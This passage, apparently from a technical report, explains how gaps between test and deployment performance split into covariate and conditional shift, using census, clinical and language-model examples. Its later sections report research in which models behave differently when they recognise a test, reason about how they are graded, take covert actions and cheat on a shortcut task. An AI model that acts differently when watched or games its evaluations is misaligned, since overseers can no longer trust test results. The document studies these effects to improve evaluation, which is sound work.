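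The researchers again studied an insurance model trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing about half the people in Louisiana. SHIFT flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation. The researchers updated the model only for that subgroup, using its original predictions and the demographic variables, and compared this with retraining it for everyone. The figures are AUCs, where 50 means the model ranks people no better than chance.

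| Model | Everyone | Subgroup where the original did badly | Subgroup where full retraining did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | not reported |
| Retrained for everyone on all variables | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Updated for the detected subgroup only | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The targeted update did at least as well as full retraining in every column, but its advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals always overlap. In the last column, they run from 24.6 to 59.2 and from 46.8 to 83.6. That comparison is also biased toward the targeted update, because the researchers found the subgroup by searching for people whom full retraining had harmed.

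The 2024 study pointed to income rather than demographics for the same pair of states. It treated sex, age and race as baseline variables, which its method can't score, while SHIFT tested them together with marital status and citizenship. The studies also used different samples and separately trained models. A developer should therefore treat either result as a list of variables to investigate.

In another case, a readmission model was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT's top explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency-department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number in different ways. After they corrected this difference, the test for covariate shift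 was no longer significant.

This is stronger evidence than the clinicians' explanation for the heart-failure result, because the researchers found a specific fault and correcting it changed the result. Singh and colleagues remark that patients at safety-net hospitals use emergency departments for different reasons, and an analyst who never checked the records could easily have accepted that plausible explanation.

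### When a test fails to reject

When a test in SHIFT fails to reject its hypothesis, the analyst raises no alarm in the stage that searches for a subgroup, but flags the covariates as a possible cause in the stage that searches for an explanation. Failing to reject the hypothesis does not show that it is true in either stage.

The absence of an alarm may mean that no sizable subgroup got much worse, or that the sample was too small to tell. In one simulation where outcomes changed for 7.8% of cases, SHIFT detected the change in only 56% of the simulated datasets, and the better of two competing tests detected it in 26%. The search may also pick the wrong subgroup, and the hypothesis does not cover a decline confined to fewer cases than ε. To show that a particular subgroup did not get much worse, an analyst needs a confidence interval for its decline that lies entirely below τ.

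SHIFT guarantees that, in large samples, it will flag the true explanation at least 95% of the time if that explanation is among the candidates, but it does not guarantee that a flagged set is the true explanation. With little data, SHIFT can rule out few candidates, so a long list of flagged sets may only reflect a small sample. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests tend to flag more sets than necessary, and argue that this may be preferable to missing a possible remedy. A p-value of 0.8 for a set of covariates does not mean there is an 80% chance that they caused the decline.

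The hypotheses are also one-sided. A candidate fails only if the actual decline exceeds its predicted decline by more than τ, so a candidate that greatly overpredicts the decline in every subgroup would pass. Comparing the predicted and actual declines would reveal the overprediction.

Text adds another difficulty because explaining the gap requires covariates that people can interpret. Singh and colleagues tested a classifier of toxic online comments using 768 numbers that a neural network computed from each comment. The classifier was 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mentioned women than on the rest. Using SHIFT, they found a subgroup with a decline of more than 5 points from covariate shift, but no significant decline from conditional shift (p = 0.83). The 768 numbers have no individual meaning, so the researchers used GPT-4o and their own reading to compare the comments. In the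 affected subgroup, comments that mentioned women were more often about politics, society, race and identity. This is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it with SHIFT.

Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 cases in the smallest subgroup of interest, which means 2,000 cases in total if ε is 5%. Rare misbehavior would require many more. If a model violates a policy on 1% of a subgroup's requests in testing and 2% in deployment, 100 requests from each would contain about one and two violations, respectively, far too few to detect the difference.

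## Which kind of shift has accounted for more of the gaps measured so far?

In the few studies that have applied one method to many pairs of populations, conditional shift has mostly been the larger part of the gap. These studies cover census records, traffic data and social experiments, but hardly any text data. Single case studies can't show which part is usually larger, because results differ from case to case. Conditional shift made up most of the employment model's loss of accuracy in Maryland, while covariate shift made up all of the standard network's loss on newer satellite images.

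### The WhyShift benchmark

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built the WhyShift benchmark from five datasets, three on American households and two on traffic. They trained models on data from one place or year, tested them on data from another, and used DISDE to split the best XGBoost model's drop in accuracy for each pair into one conditional term and two covariate terms. They chose the seven pairs below to illustrate a wide range of shifts. The last column gives the conditional term's share of the drop.

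| Prediction | Trained on → applied to | Covariates | Accuracy lost, in points | Conditional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 7 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | California → Puerto Rico | 9 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 21 | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 18 | 16.5 | 62% |
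| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 47 | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 18 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Younger → older Californians | 9 | 11.2 | 0% |

The last pair is artificial. The researchers resampled one state's data to change the age mix, because they found so little covariate shift in the natural pairs.

Conditional shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, and for more than 60% of the loss in 70.2% of them. The paper's introduction gives 80% instead of 87.2% for what seems to be the same figure. The number of pairs behind these percentages is also unclear. Liu and colleagues say that 169 pairs lost more than 8 points, but 169 looks like the total number of their natural pairs: 50 destinations for each of three household tasks, 13 for accidents, 3 for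 taxis and 3 for later years. One of those, the New York pair in the table, lost only 6.4 points. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 169, but 41 and 33 pairs out of 47 would give 87.2% and 70.2%.

The pattern is strong whichever of these figures is used, but it may rest on fewer pairs than the paper states. The pairs are far from independent, since 163 of the 169 start from California, Mississippi or Nebraska. A 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again finds that conditional shift is the most common kind.

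### What happened to methods built for covariate shift

Many methods for making models robust assume covariate shift, where the best prediction for each input is the same in both populations, so a single model can do well in both. Under conditional shift, the best prediction for the same census record may differ between California and Puerto Rico, and no training method can learn that difference from Californian data alone.

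Liu and colleagues tested 22 algorithms in about 86,000 configurations. Distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well on the worst of a range of possible populations, did well on some of the seven pairs and badly on others. Methods that rebalance groups or enforce fairness did about as well as the XGBoost models they were built on. Tree-based models such as XGBoost were among the most accurate in the new population for six of the seven pairs, but they lost about as much accuracy as the others, so they were probably more accurate to begin with. Among the 45 methods compared in the 2025 revision, the robust ones did no better than ordinary ones.

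The kind of shift also affected whether test scores were a good guide for choosing a model. Across all the configurations, accuracy in the first population explained 84% of the variance in accuracy in the second for the artificial age shift, 75% for New York over time, and between 4% and 51% for the other five pairs. But the relationship did not consistently weaken as the conditional share grew. Accuracy in the first population explained 4% of the variance for the accident data, which had a conditional share of 60%, and 51% for the taxi data, which had a share of 100%.

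Information from the new population helped more than the choice of algorithm. For the Puerto Rico pair, the researchers looked for the people whose outcomes differed most from those of similar Californians, and found college graduates in business and education jobs. They suspected that language mattered in these jobs, and adding a census column on English proficiency reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column did not significantly improve the Californian model's performance in South Dakota, where the loss was 9.9 points and 65% of it was conditional. A large conditional part can therefore have a different cause in each new population.

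Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied the three household tasks for 7,650 pairs of states. They wrote each census record out as text, used a language model to convert the text into numbers, and trained a small network on them. They then adjusted the network with 32 labeled cases from the new state. On the insurance task, this improved performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the most severe conditional shift as measured by DISDE. This is some evidence that the conditional term identifies where new labels are worth collecting.

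### Replicated experiments

Scientists face a similar question when an experiment gives different results in different places. They are comparing *effects*, where an effect is the average difference in outcomes between people who received a treatment and people who did not. Researchers who fail to replicate a result often suggest that their study had a different mix of participants from the original, which would be covariate shift.

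Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, checked such claims for three pairs of studies. They reweighted the participants in each replication to match those in the original, and also allowed for chance and for journals' preference for significant results.

In the first pair, students watched a video of a car crash, and half of them then recalled it while following a moving dot with their eyes. Among 82 Dutch students, the eye movements reduced the number of correct answers about the video by 1.14 out of 15. Among 120 Californian students, the reduction was 0.09. Reweighting for depression, age, sex and initial reactions to the memory made little or no difference to this gap, although the replicators had pointed out that their students were more depressed. The unexplained part was large and statistically significant.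 Another replication in the Netherlands also found almost no effect, so national culture is not an obvious explanation either.

In the second pair, a comedy clip raised the value students placed on delayed payments by about $3 in the original study and lowered it by 6 cents in the replication. Neither the mix of students nor their reported mood explained the difference. Chance and selective publication could explain all of it, so it may not reflect any shift.

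The third pair tested whether reminding people about accuracy makes them better at sharing true rather than false headlines about Covid-19. The benefit was less than half as large in the replication, and the mix of participants explained essentially none of the difference. But when Jin and colleagues analyzed true and false headlines separately, reweighting roughly halved both discrepancies, and the two changes canceled out in the combined measure. These estimates were not statistically significant, but they are a reason to analyze the components of a composite score separately before concluding that covariates don't matter.

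Larger collections give similar results. Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Is it who you are or where you are?*, reanalyzed job-training experiments with 69,399 welfare recipients at 59 sites. By one of their measures, giving every site the same mix of people on 23 covariates removed only about 10% of the variation in effects between sites. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), by Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, covers 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. After reweighting, confidence intervals calculated from one site still missed the result at another too often.

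A change in covariates is less likely to produce a gap between experimental effects than a gap between error rates. Older participants may remember less than younger ones, but if eye movements affect both groups equally, a change in the age mix changes the average score without changing the effect. The small share of the gap that covariates explain in these experiments therefore can't be applied directly to gaps in accuracy or violation rates.

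### Using one part to bound the other

*Beyond Reweighting* also reports that, across the 680 studies, the size of the covariate shift often gave an upper bound on the size of the conditional shift, but only after the researchers had standardized both. This bound is useful because a researcher planning to apply a result elsewhere can usually measure covariate shift in advance but not conditional shift.

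One way to standardize the two parts is to divide each by the standard deviation of the variation that could produce it. In the first worked example, the average violation rate for a request's kind has a standard deviation of 1.96 points in evaluation, so the covariate part of −2.0 points is about 1.0 standard deviation in size. Outcomes among requests of the same kind have a standard deviation of about 18 points, because each response either violates the policy or does not. The conditional part of +1.2 points is only 0.07 standard deviations.

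The standardized conditional part is thus well below the covariate part, as the finding would suggest. But before release, the developer would know only the 1.0, from which it could conclude only that the conditional part is at most about 18 points. That limit is too high to be useful when the violation rate is around 3%. If high-risk requests had made up 57% of deployment instead of 10%, the same calculation would give a limit of about 1.1 points, which might be useful.

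The theory offered for the pattern assumes that sites differ because of random disturbances, which affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics to a similar degree. The observed difference in covariates then indicates how much else has probably changed. The theory does not cover deliberate or one-directional differences. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) develops guarantees for shifts with a known direction, and *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) separates a systematic shift from the random disturbances around it.

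Safety tests deliberately include a much larger share of difficult prompts than real use does. The bound is therefore more plausible for comparing one month of real use with another than for comparing a test with real use, although the replication studies tested neither comparison.

### How far the pattern depends on the data

Among the five pairs in the WhyShift table that compare places, the two with the fewest covariates have the highest conditional shares, and the one with the most covariates has the lowest. We would expect this pattern if omitted covariates cause much of the conditional shift, as Liu and colleagues suspect. But five hand-picked pairs are too few to establish that cause, and differences in how each city recorded its taxi rides could have contributed to the taxi pair's 100% conditional share.

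The conditional share also seems to depend on the type of comparison. With the same 18 covariates, the conditional share for predicting insurance was 62% between two states and 13% within one state over seven years. A developer who tests and releases a model in the same market may be closer to the within-state case, but that result comes from a single pair.

The choice of method probably didn't create the pattern. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that conditional shift is not well defined when the two populations contain different kinds of input, and proposes a new measure for that situation. DISDE's conditional term covers only cases found in both populations, so unmatched cases can't inflate it, though it may miss some conditional shift. The features used as X can matter much more than the method. In the satellite experiment, switching to a different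 network moved most of the loss into the conditional term.

Medicine has no comparable collection of splits, partly because few public datasets cover several hospitals, as *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) points out. It cites work in which several leading methods for handling shifts did not improve predictions of death across the hospitals in one such dataset. This is only weak evidence that conditional shift dominated, because such methods also struggled with the artificial age shift in WhyShift. In the heart-failure example, most of the drop came from covariate shift.

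For images and text, Liu and colleagues expect covariate shift to dominate. A photograph or sentence usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so the correct label should seldom depend on the source of the image or text. The standard result for satellite images fits this expectation. So does the toxic-comment classifier studied by Singh and colleagues, who detected covariate shift but no significant conditional shift. Two examples are weak evidence, though, and nobody appears to have published a text equivalent of WhyShift.

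The expectation also depends on the text containing the relevant information. Zeng and colleagues turned census records into sentences, but if a Puerto Rican worker's record doesn't include English proficiency, the sentence won't either. Conditional shift can also come from the language model itself. In the simulated consumer panels that Tigre and Souto study, for example, the model may overstate how eager real young urban shoppers are to buy.

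Developers who split a language model's behavior gap usually have to use summaries such as topic, length and severity as X to keep enough overlap between the evaluation and deployment populations. This makes their task more like predicting income from nine census columns than labeling a photograph, so a large conditional part would not be surprising.

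## How can behavior shift, given the input, when the model has not changed?

If a language model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and sampling settings (which control how randomly it picks words) stay the same, the same complete input leads to the same distribution of responses in testing and in use. The complete input is everything the model receives before it responds, including the user's messages, any tool results, and the *system prompt*, which contains instructions from the developer that users normally don't see. By contrast, two people with the same census record can have different incomes because they live in different labor markets.

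Let z be the complete input together with these settings, and let m(z) be the average outcome under a fixed grader. The conditional difference among cases with recorded covariates x is then

$$
m_D(x) - m_E(x) = \sum_z \bigl[p_D(z\mid x) - p_E(z\mid x)\bigr]\,m(z).
$$

This is the earlier formula for hidden covariate shift, without the term for the remaining conditional shift. If neither the model nor the grader changes, all the conditional shift in a response's behavior comes from parts of z that X leaves out.

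A control experiment is consistent with this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared runs of 37 open-weight models on 120 harmless prompts, with each prompt identical to the last character between runs. The measured rates differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by 0.83 at most, which is one prompt in 120. However, harmless prompts are an easy case because models rarely refuse them.

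A change of grader can produce several points of conditional shift even when z is the same. In the main experiment by Nayan and colleagues, a line in the prompt described a harmful request as a real situation. The models complied with 12.2% of these requests according to a language-model judge, but 17.3% according to a keyword grader. A developer who used one grader before release and the other afterward could see about 5 points of conditional shift with no change in behavior. Williams and colleagues had to use recomputed test results for GPT-5 because the graders had changed since its release.

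Performance gaps can also arise when the correct answer changes but the model's answer doesn't. For example, a model that gives the same answer as before about who leads a country may be wrong after an election. If Y describes a whole conversation, it also depends on what users write after each response.

Conditions can change during a deployment too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. They could not separate the causes, which may include updates to the system prompt and changes in what users asked.

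### The same cause under two labels

Suppose 10% of requests are high-risk in both testing and deployment. In deployment, the model violates the content policy on 8% of high-risk requests and 2% of ordinary ones, or 2.6% overall. But every test prompt includes a line of formatting instructions that real users never write, and this cue halves both rates. The violation rate in testing is therefore 1.3%, and the gap is +1.3 points.

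If X records only the kind of request, the mix is the same in the test and in deployment, so the whole gap is conditional shift. If X also records the cue, the two populations don't overlap, because every test prompt has the cue and no real request does. The developer then can't calculate the split from these data. But if the cue is the only relevant difference, the argument about fixed models implies that the test result would have been 2.6% without it, so the whole gap is covariate shift.

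The developer can create overlap by removing the cue from a random half of the test prompts. The test average becomes 1.95%, and the gap shrinks to +0.65 points.

| Test prompts with the cue | What X records | Covariate shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Kind of request | 0 | +1.3 |
| All | Kind of request and cue | no overlap | no overlap |
| Half | Kind of request | 0 | +0.65 |
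| Half | Kind of request and cue | +0.65 | 0 |

The label therefore depends on the developer's records, although the cause is the same in every row. Reweighting by the kind of request can't correct for the cue in any row. But when half the prompts are changed, the developer can give all the weight to the prompts without the cue, which gives the correct 2.6%.

### Recognizing a test

Cues like this one may also lead a model to recognize that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, whether or not it changes the model's behavior. It is not an additional input, because the model bases it on cues in z. A cue can also affect responses without recognition, for example if a model answers multiple-choice questions differently from open ones.

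Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had the model classify records of its own work, as mentioned earlier. They also used monitors to search its written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
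|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment evaluation | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The model seemed to classify records mostly by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

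Smaller models rely on format even more. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain how they identified tests. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60% of those given by models with around 12 billion. Rewriting 200 test prompts to remove such cues changed the models' classification 48% of the time on average, so removing all the cues from an existing test is difficult.

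Different measures of whether a model recognizes evaluations can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the model raised the possibility of a test without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer who tracked only spontaneous statements would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

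Asking a model whether it is being tested may draw its attention to that possibility. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided asking by training a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. Across four sets of deception tests, the share of prompts that the probe classified as test-like ranged from 37% to 100%.

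However, probes for evaluation awareness don't agree well with models' own statements of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the two prompt by prompt in six open-weight models and found correlations below 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no stated awareness, which left little variation for a probe to predict.

To test probes and other internal measures against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its response whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the measures they tried reliably predicted the symbol. Developers therefore don't yet have a reliable way to tell whether a model recognized a particular prompt as a test without mentioning it.

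### Measuring the effect on behavior

None of these rates measures how much recognition contributes to a gap. Let $r_E$ and $r_D$ be the shares of evaluation and deployment cases in which the model identifies the input as a test, correctly or not. Let $e$ be the average change in the violation rate when it does, and suppose $e$ is the same in both populations. The contribution to the gap is then $(r_D - r_E)\,e$.

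If recognizing a test lowers violations by 2 points, and the right recognition rates are those measured by asking GPT-5.2, recognition contributes about +1.9 points to the gap between evaluation and deployment. If the same effect occurs only when the model states that it recognizes the test, which it does in 1.2% of tests, the contribution is about 0.02 points. If recognition has no effect on behavior, the contribution is zero even when the model recognizes every test.

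Researchers measure an effect on behavior with *paired prompts*: they send the model the same request with and without a cue, keep everything else in z the same, and compare the responses. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test four models in English and five Indian languages, with 199 harmful requests and 200 benign ones. The sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant." preceded each request, and in four of the five conditions a note followed that sentence. The judge that identified refusals did not see the note. The table shows the change in the refusal rate compared with no note, in percentage points.

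| Content of the note | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs responses to improve the product | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The last two rows are the most informative to compare. Both notes mention logging and neither uses the word "test" or "evaluation", but only one mentions a safety review. The difference of 4.6 points on harmful requests (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7) therefore separates the effect of mentioning a safety review from the effect of mentioning monitoring or having any note at all. The benign requests show whether a cue makes a model more careful about harm or just more likely to refuse any request.

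Garg and colleagues analyzed the pairs with *McNemar's test*, which ignores prompts that had the same result in both conditions. If b prompts lead to a refusal only with the cue and c only without it, the effect among n prompts is (b − c)/n. The test statistic is

$$
\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},
$$

which is significant at the 5% level above about 3.84. For example, if 40 of 200 prompts lead to a refusal only with the cue and 12 only without it, the effect is +14 points and the statistic is 784/52, or about 15.

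These pairs measure the effect of an explicit statement. To measure how much the cues in an existing test contribute to its gap, a developer would have to remove them from the prompts and compare the new responses with the original ones. The result applies to deployment only if the requests resemble real ones, since a cue that changes responses to blatant requests may not change responses to borderline ones.

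The measured effect of a test framing also depends on what it is compared with. Nayan and colleagues added different framings to 200 harmful requests and sent them to 35 of their models. According to the language-model judge, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests without any framing, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Comparing the test framing with no framing would suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, but compliance was slightly higher under the test framing than under the real one, by only 1 point. Some of the drop from the unframed rate may come from drawing attention to the consequences of a response.

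The averages hide large differences between models. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant effect, and one model's compliance rate rose by 30 percentage points under a hypothetical framing. With the keyword grader, only one effect was significant.

In a separate experiment, they sent one small model 2,587 pairs of requests that described the same task as either real or hypothetical. The model outright refused 16.5% of the real requests and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. But clear compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, and over 70% of the responses in both conditions were too ambiguous to classify as either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model did more harm when it refused less, and a hypothetical request is also not the same as a test.

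Among the models tested, those better at distinguishing test conversations from real ones changed their behavior *less* in response to framing (correlation −0.79). This relationship might have other causes, but it is a clear reason not to use a model's recognition rate to estimate how much framing affects its behavior.

### When a test cue changes little

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long agent tasks at OpenAI in which a model meets a warning, a restriction or another obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Adding a statement that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. But describing what the test measured substantially raised success rates when the description was correct and substantially lowered them when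 it was wrong.

They suggest that models do worse in tests partly because they guess the wrong objective. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated incorrect objectives in their reasoning, which supports this explanation. The experiment supports it less strongly, because a prompt that describes the objective also gives the model information about how to succeed. The experiment shows that a belief about the objective could cause such a gap, but not how much of the actual gap such a belief causes.

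Other results also suggest that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks a test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its capabilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its safety. Part of that difference could arise because more dangerous requests prompt more reasoning about safety. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) likewise found that awareness of a test can push behavior in opposite directions. A model may refuse because it expects a safety test, or comply because it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real. If both happen in the same test, the average effect could be near zero even though many individual responses change.

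Researchers have also edited the model's reasoning to add or remove statements about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which these edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, and others in which they changed how often a model took covert actions.

Removing a model's statements that it is being tested doesn't necessarily remove the effect of recognizing the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) used a model trained to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests. After they removed every detected statement of awareness from its reasoning, its annotation rate still differed by 7 points between test-like and deployment-like prompts.

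Changing a model's internal activity is harder to interpret than changing its prompt. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 neurons associated with statements about being tested. When they held these neurons at the level they usually have on other text, the statements almost disappeared. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, also refused fewer harmful requests. But the missing statements accounted for only 4–10% of this decrease, and about half came from the neurons' direct influence on refusal. An analyst who attributed the whole decrease to lost awareness would have overestimated the effect of that loss.

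Most of these experiments used small or older models, and the effect can change from one version to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's recent models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark reduced the rate of cheating from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that developers should repeat the measurement for each new model.

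Developers don't always publish such measurements. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to affect a substantive choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of how much behavior changed or in which direction. Without both, readers can't tell whether to expect more or less misbehavior in real use than in the audit.

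### Users as part of the conditions

The user's messages are part of z, so different users can get different behavior from the same model on what an evaluator would call the same case. The difference can be large. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people using language models named a relevant condition about 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone. The drop was smaller for choosing the right course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance, which the models alone did in 56.3% of cases and the people using them did in less than 44.2%.

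The control group mostly used search engines or familiar health websites. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used a language model. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

The three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of cases during conversations with users, compared with 91–99% when they worked alone. Part of this drop comes from what the users wrote. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording may also matter. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

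If X records only the scenario and Y is whether the model mentions a relevant condition, this part of the drop is conditional shift. If X recorded the full text of the messages, this part would be covariate shift, but there would be almost no overlap between the doctors' complete descriptions and what the users wrote.

The rest of the drop occurred after the models had responded. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The fixed-model argument doesn't apply to this step, because Y is now the person's answer rather than the model's. A conditional shift could therefore remain even if an evaluator recorded every word the model received.

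The models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions for users or a clearer main recommendation. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether better benchmark scores would lead to better results with real users.

The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models that played the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real users did. The scenarios in which they struggled to name conditions were not consistently the ones in which people struggled. A developer who relied on the simulation would have underestimated the drop in performance and learned little about which medical problems were most likely to cause difficulty for real users.

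## How would an evaluator carry out the split on a language model?

Developers of language models can often measure the counterfactual mean by running the model on real requests under test conditions and grading the responses, whereas wage researchers have to estimate it from other people's wages.

### The two-by-two design

The experiment crosses two factors, inputs and conditions. The inputs are either test prompts or real user requests. The conditions (the system prompt, tools, sampling settings and everything else around the user's messages) are either the test's or the product's. The first worked example gives a violation rate for each of the four cells.

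| | Test conditions | Real conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Real inputs | 1.4% | 2.6% |

With evaluation as the reference, the split goes down the first column and then across the bottom row, giving −2.0 points for the inputs and +1.2 for the conditions. With deployment as the reference, it goes across the top row and then down the second column, giving +2.2 for the conditions and −3.0 for the inputs.

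However, the 1.4% and 5.6% came from reweighting two kinds of request, and an actual run might give other figures. The 1.4% assumes that real high-risk requests resemble the high-risk test prompts. If the real requests led to violations 2.2% of the time under test conditions, the +1.2 points would divide into +0.8 for differences among requests with the same label and +0.4 for the conditions. In the example with mild and severe requests, where the model behaves the same in both settings, the run would give 2.6%, so the conditions would contribute nothing. The developer doesn't have to think of unrecorded features in advance, because the real requests used in the run already contain them.

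*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) varies one part of the conditions in this way. The experiment combined eight families of system prompt with three levels of clarity and three variants of each, and covered 13 models and up to 3,370 benchmark items per prompt. The user queries were the same for every system prompt, so they can't account for differences in the results. The system prompts affected the models' general readiness to refuse (response bias) more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability). A product whose system prompt discourages refusals may therefore have more violations than the test, even if the model recognizes harm equally well in both. This gives developers reason to record needless refusals alongside violations. All the queries came from benchmarks, so the experiment corresponds only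 to the top row of the table.

### Cells that are hard or unsafe to obtain

An ordinary safety test fills the top left cell. The developer can fill the bottom right cell only after release, and privacy limits what it can grade. Williams and colleagues used de-identified conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. A split based on such data describes only the included traffic.

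For the bottom left cell, the developer replays real requests. Before release, these must come from an earlier model's users, whose later messages in a long conversation reply to that model. Williams and colleagues, forecasting misbehavior, therefore had the new model write only the response that followed each opening. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Outside evaluators, who have no access to private conversations, can replay public ones, such as the WildChat collection from 2023–2024.

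Filling the top right cell can be dangerous because it requires sending test prompts, many of them designed to cause misbehavior, to a model connected to working tools. The model might delete real files or leak real data. Replaying real requests that involve tools raises a similar problem, because the files and services the model would need may have changed since the requests were made. Williams and colleagues point out that reconstructing them exactly may be infeasible, and that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict.

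They solve this by having another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, showing a GPT-5.4-based judge a real session and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. With the basic simulator, the judge wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session's tool results, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. This is encouraging, but sessions that one judge can't tell apart could still differ in how often they lead to rare misbehavior.

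A developer who leaves the top right cell empty can still calculate the split with evaluation as the reference, which needs only the other three cells. But they can't calculate the interaction, so they can't tell whether the order matters.

### Adjusting by weights when nobody can rerun the model

Rerunning is not always possible. The provider may have withdrawn the model, the conversations may be confidential, or trustworthy grades may cost too much to collect for every response. The evaluator then has to adjust the existing grades.

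Zhang and colleagues, who derived the deployment-weighted scores mentioned in the first section, address the cost of grading. Their evaluator has trusted grades for a random subset of the test items and cheap signals for all of them, such as an AI judge's score or the model's stated confidence. With one cheap signal S, the estimate is

$$
\hat\theta = \bar Y^{\,w}_{L} - \hat\beta\,\bigl(\bar S^{\,w}_{L} - \bar S^{\,w}_{T}\bigr),
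$$

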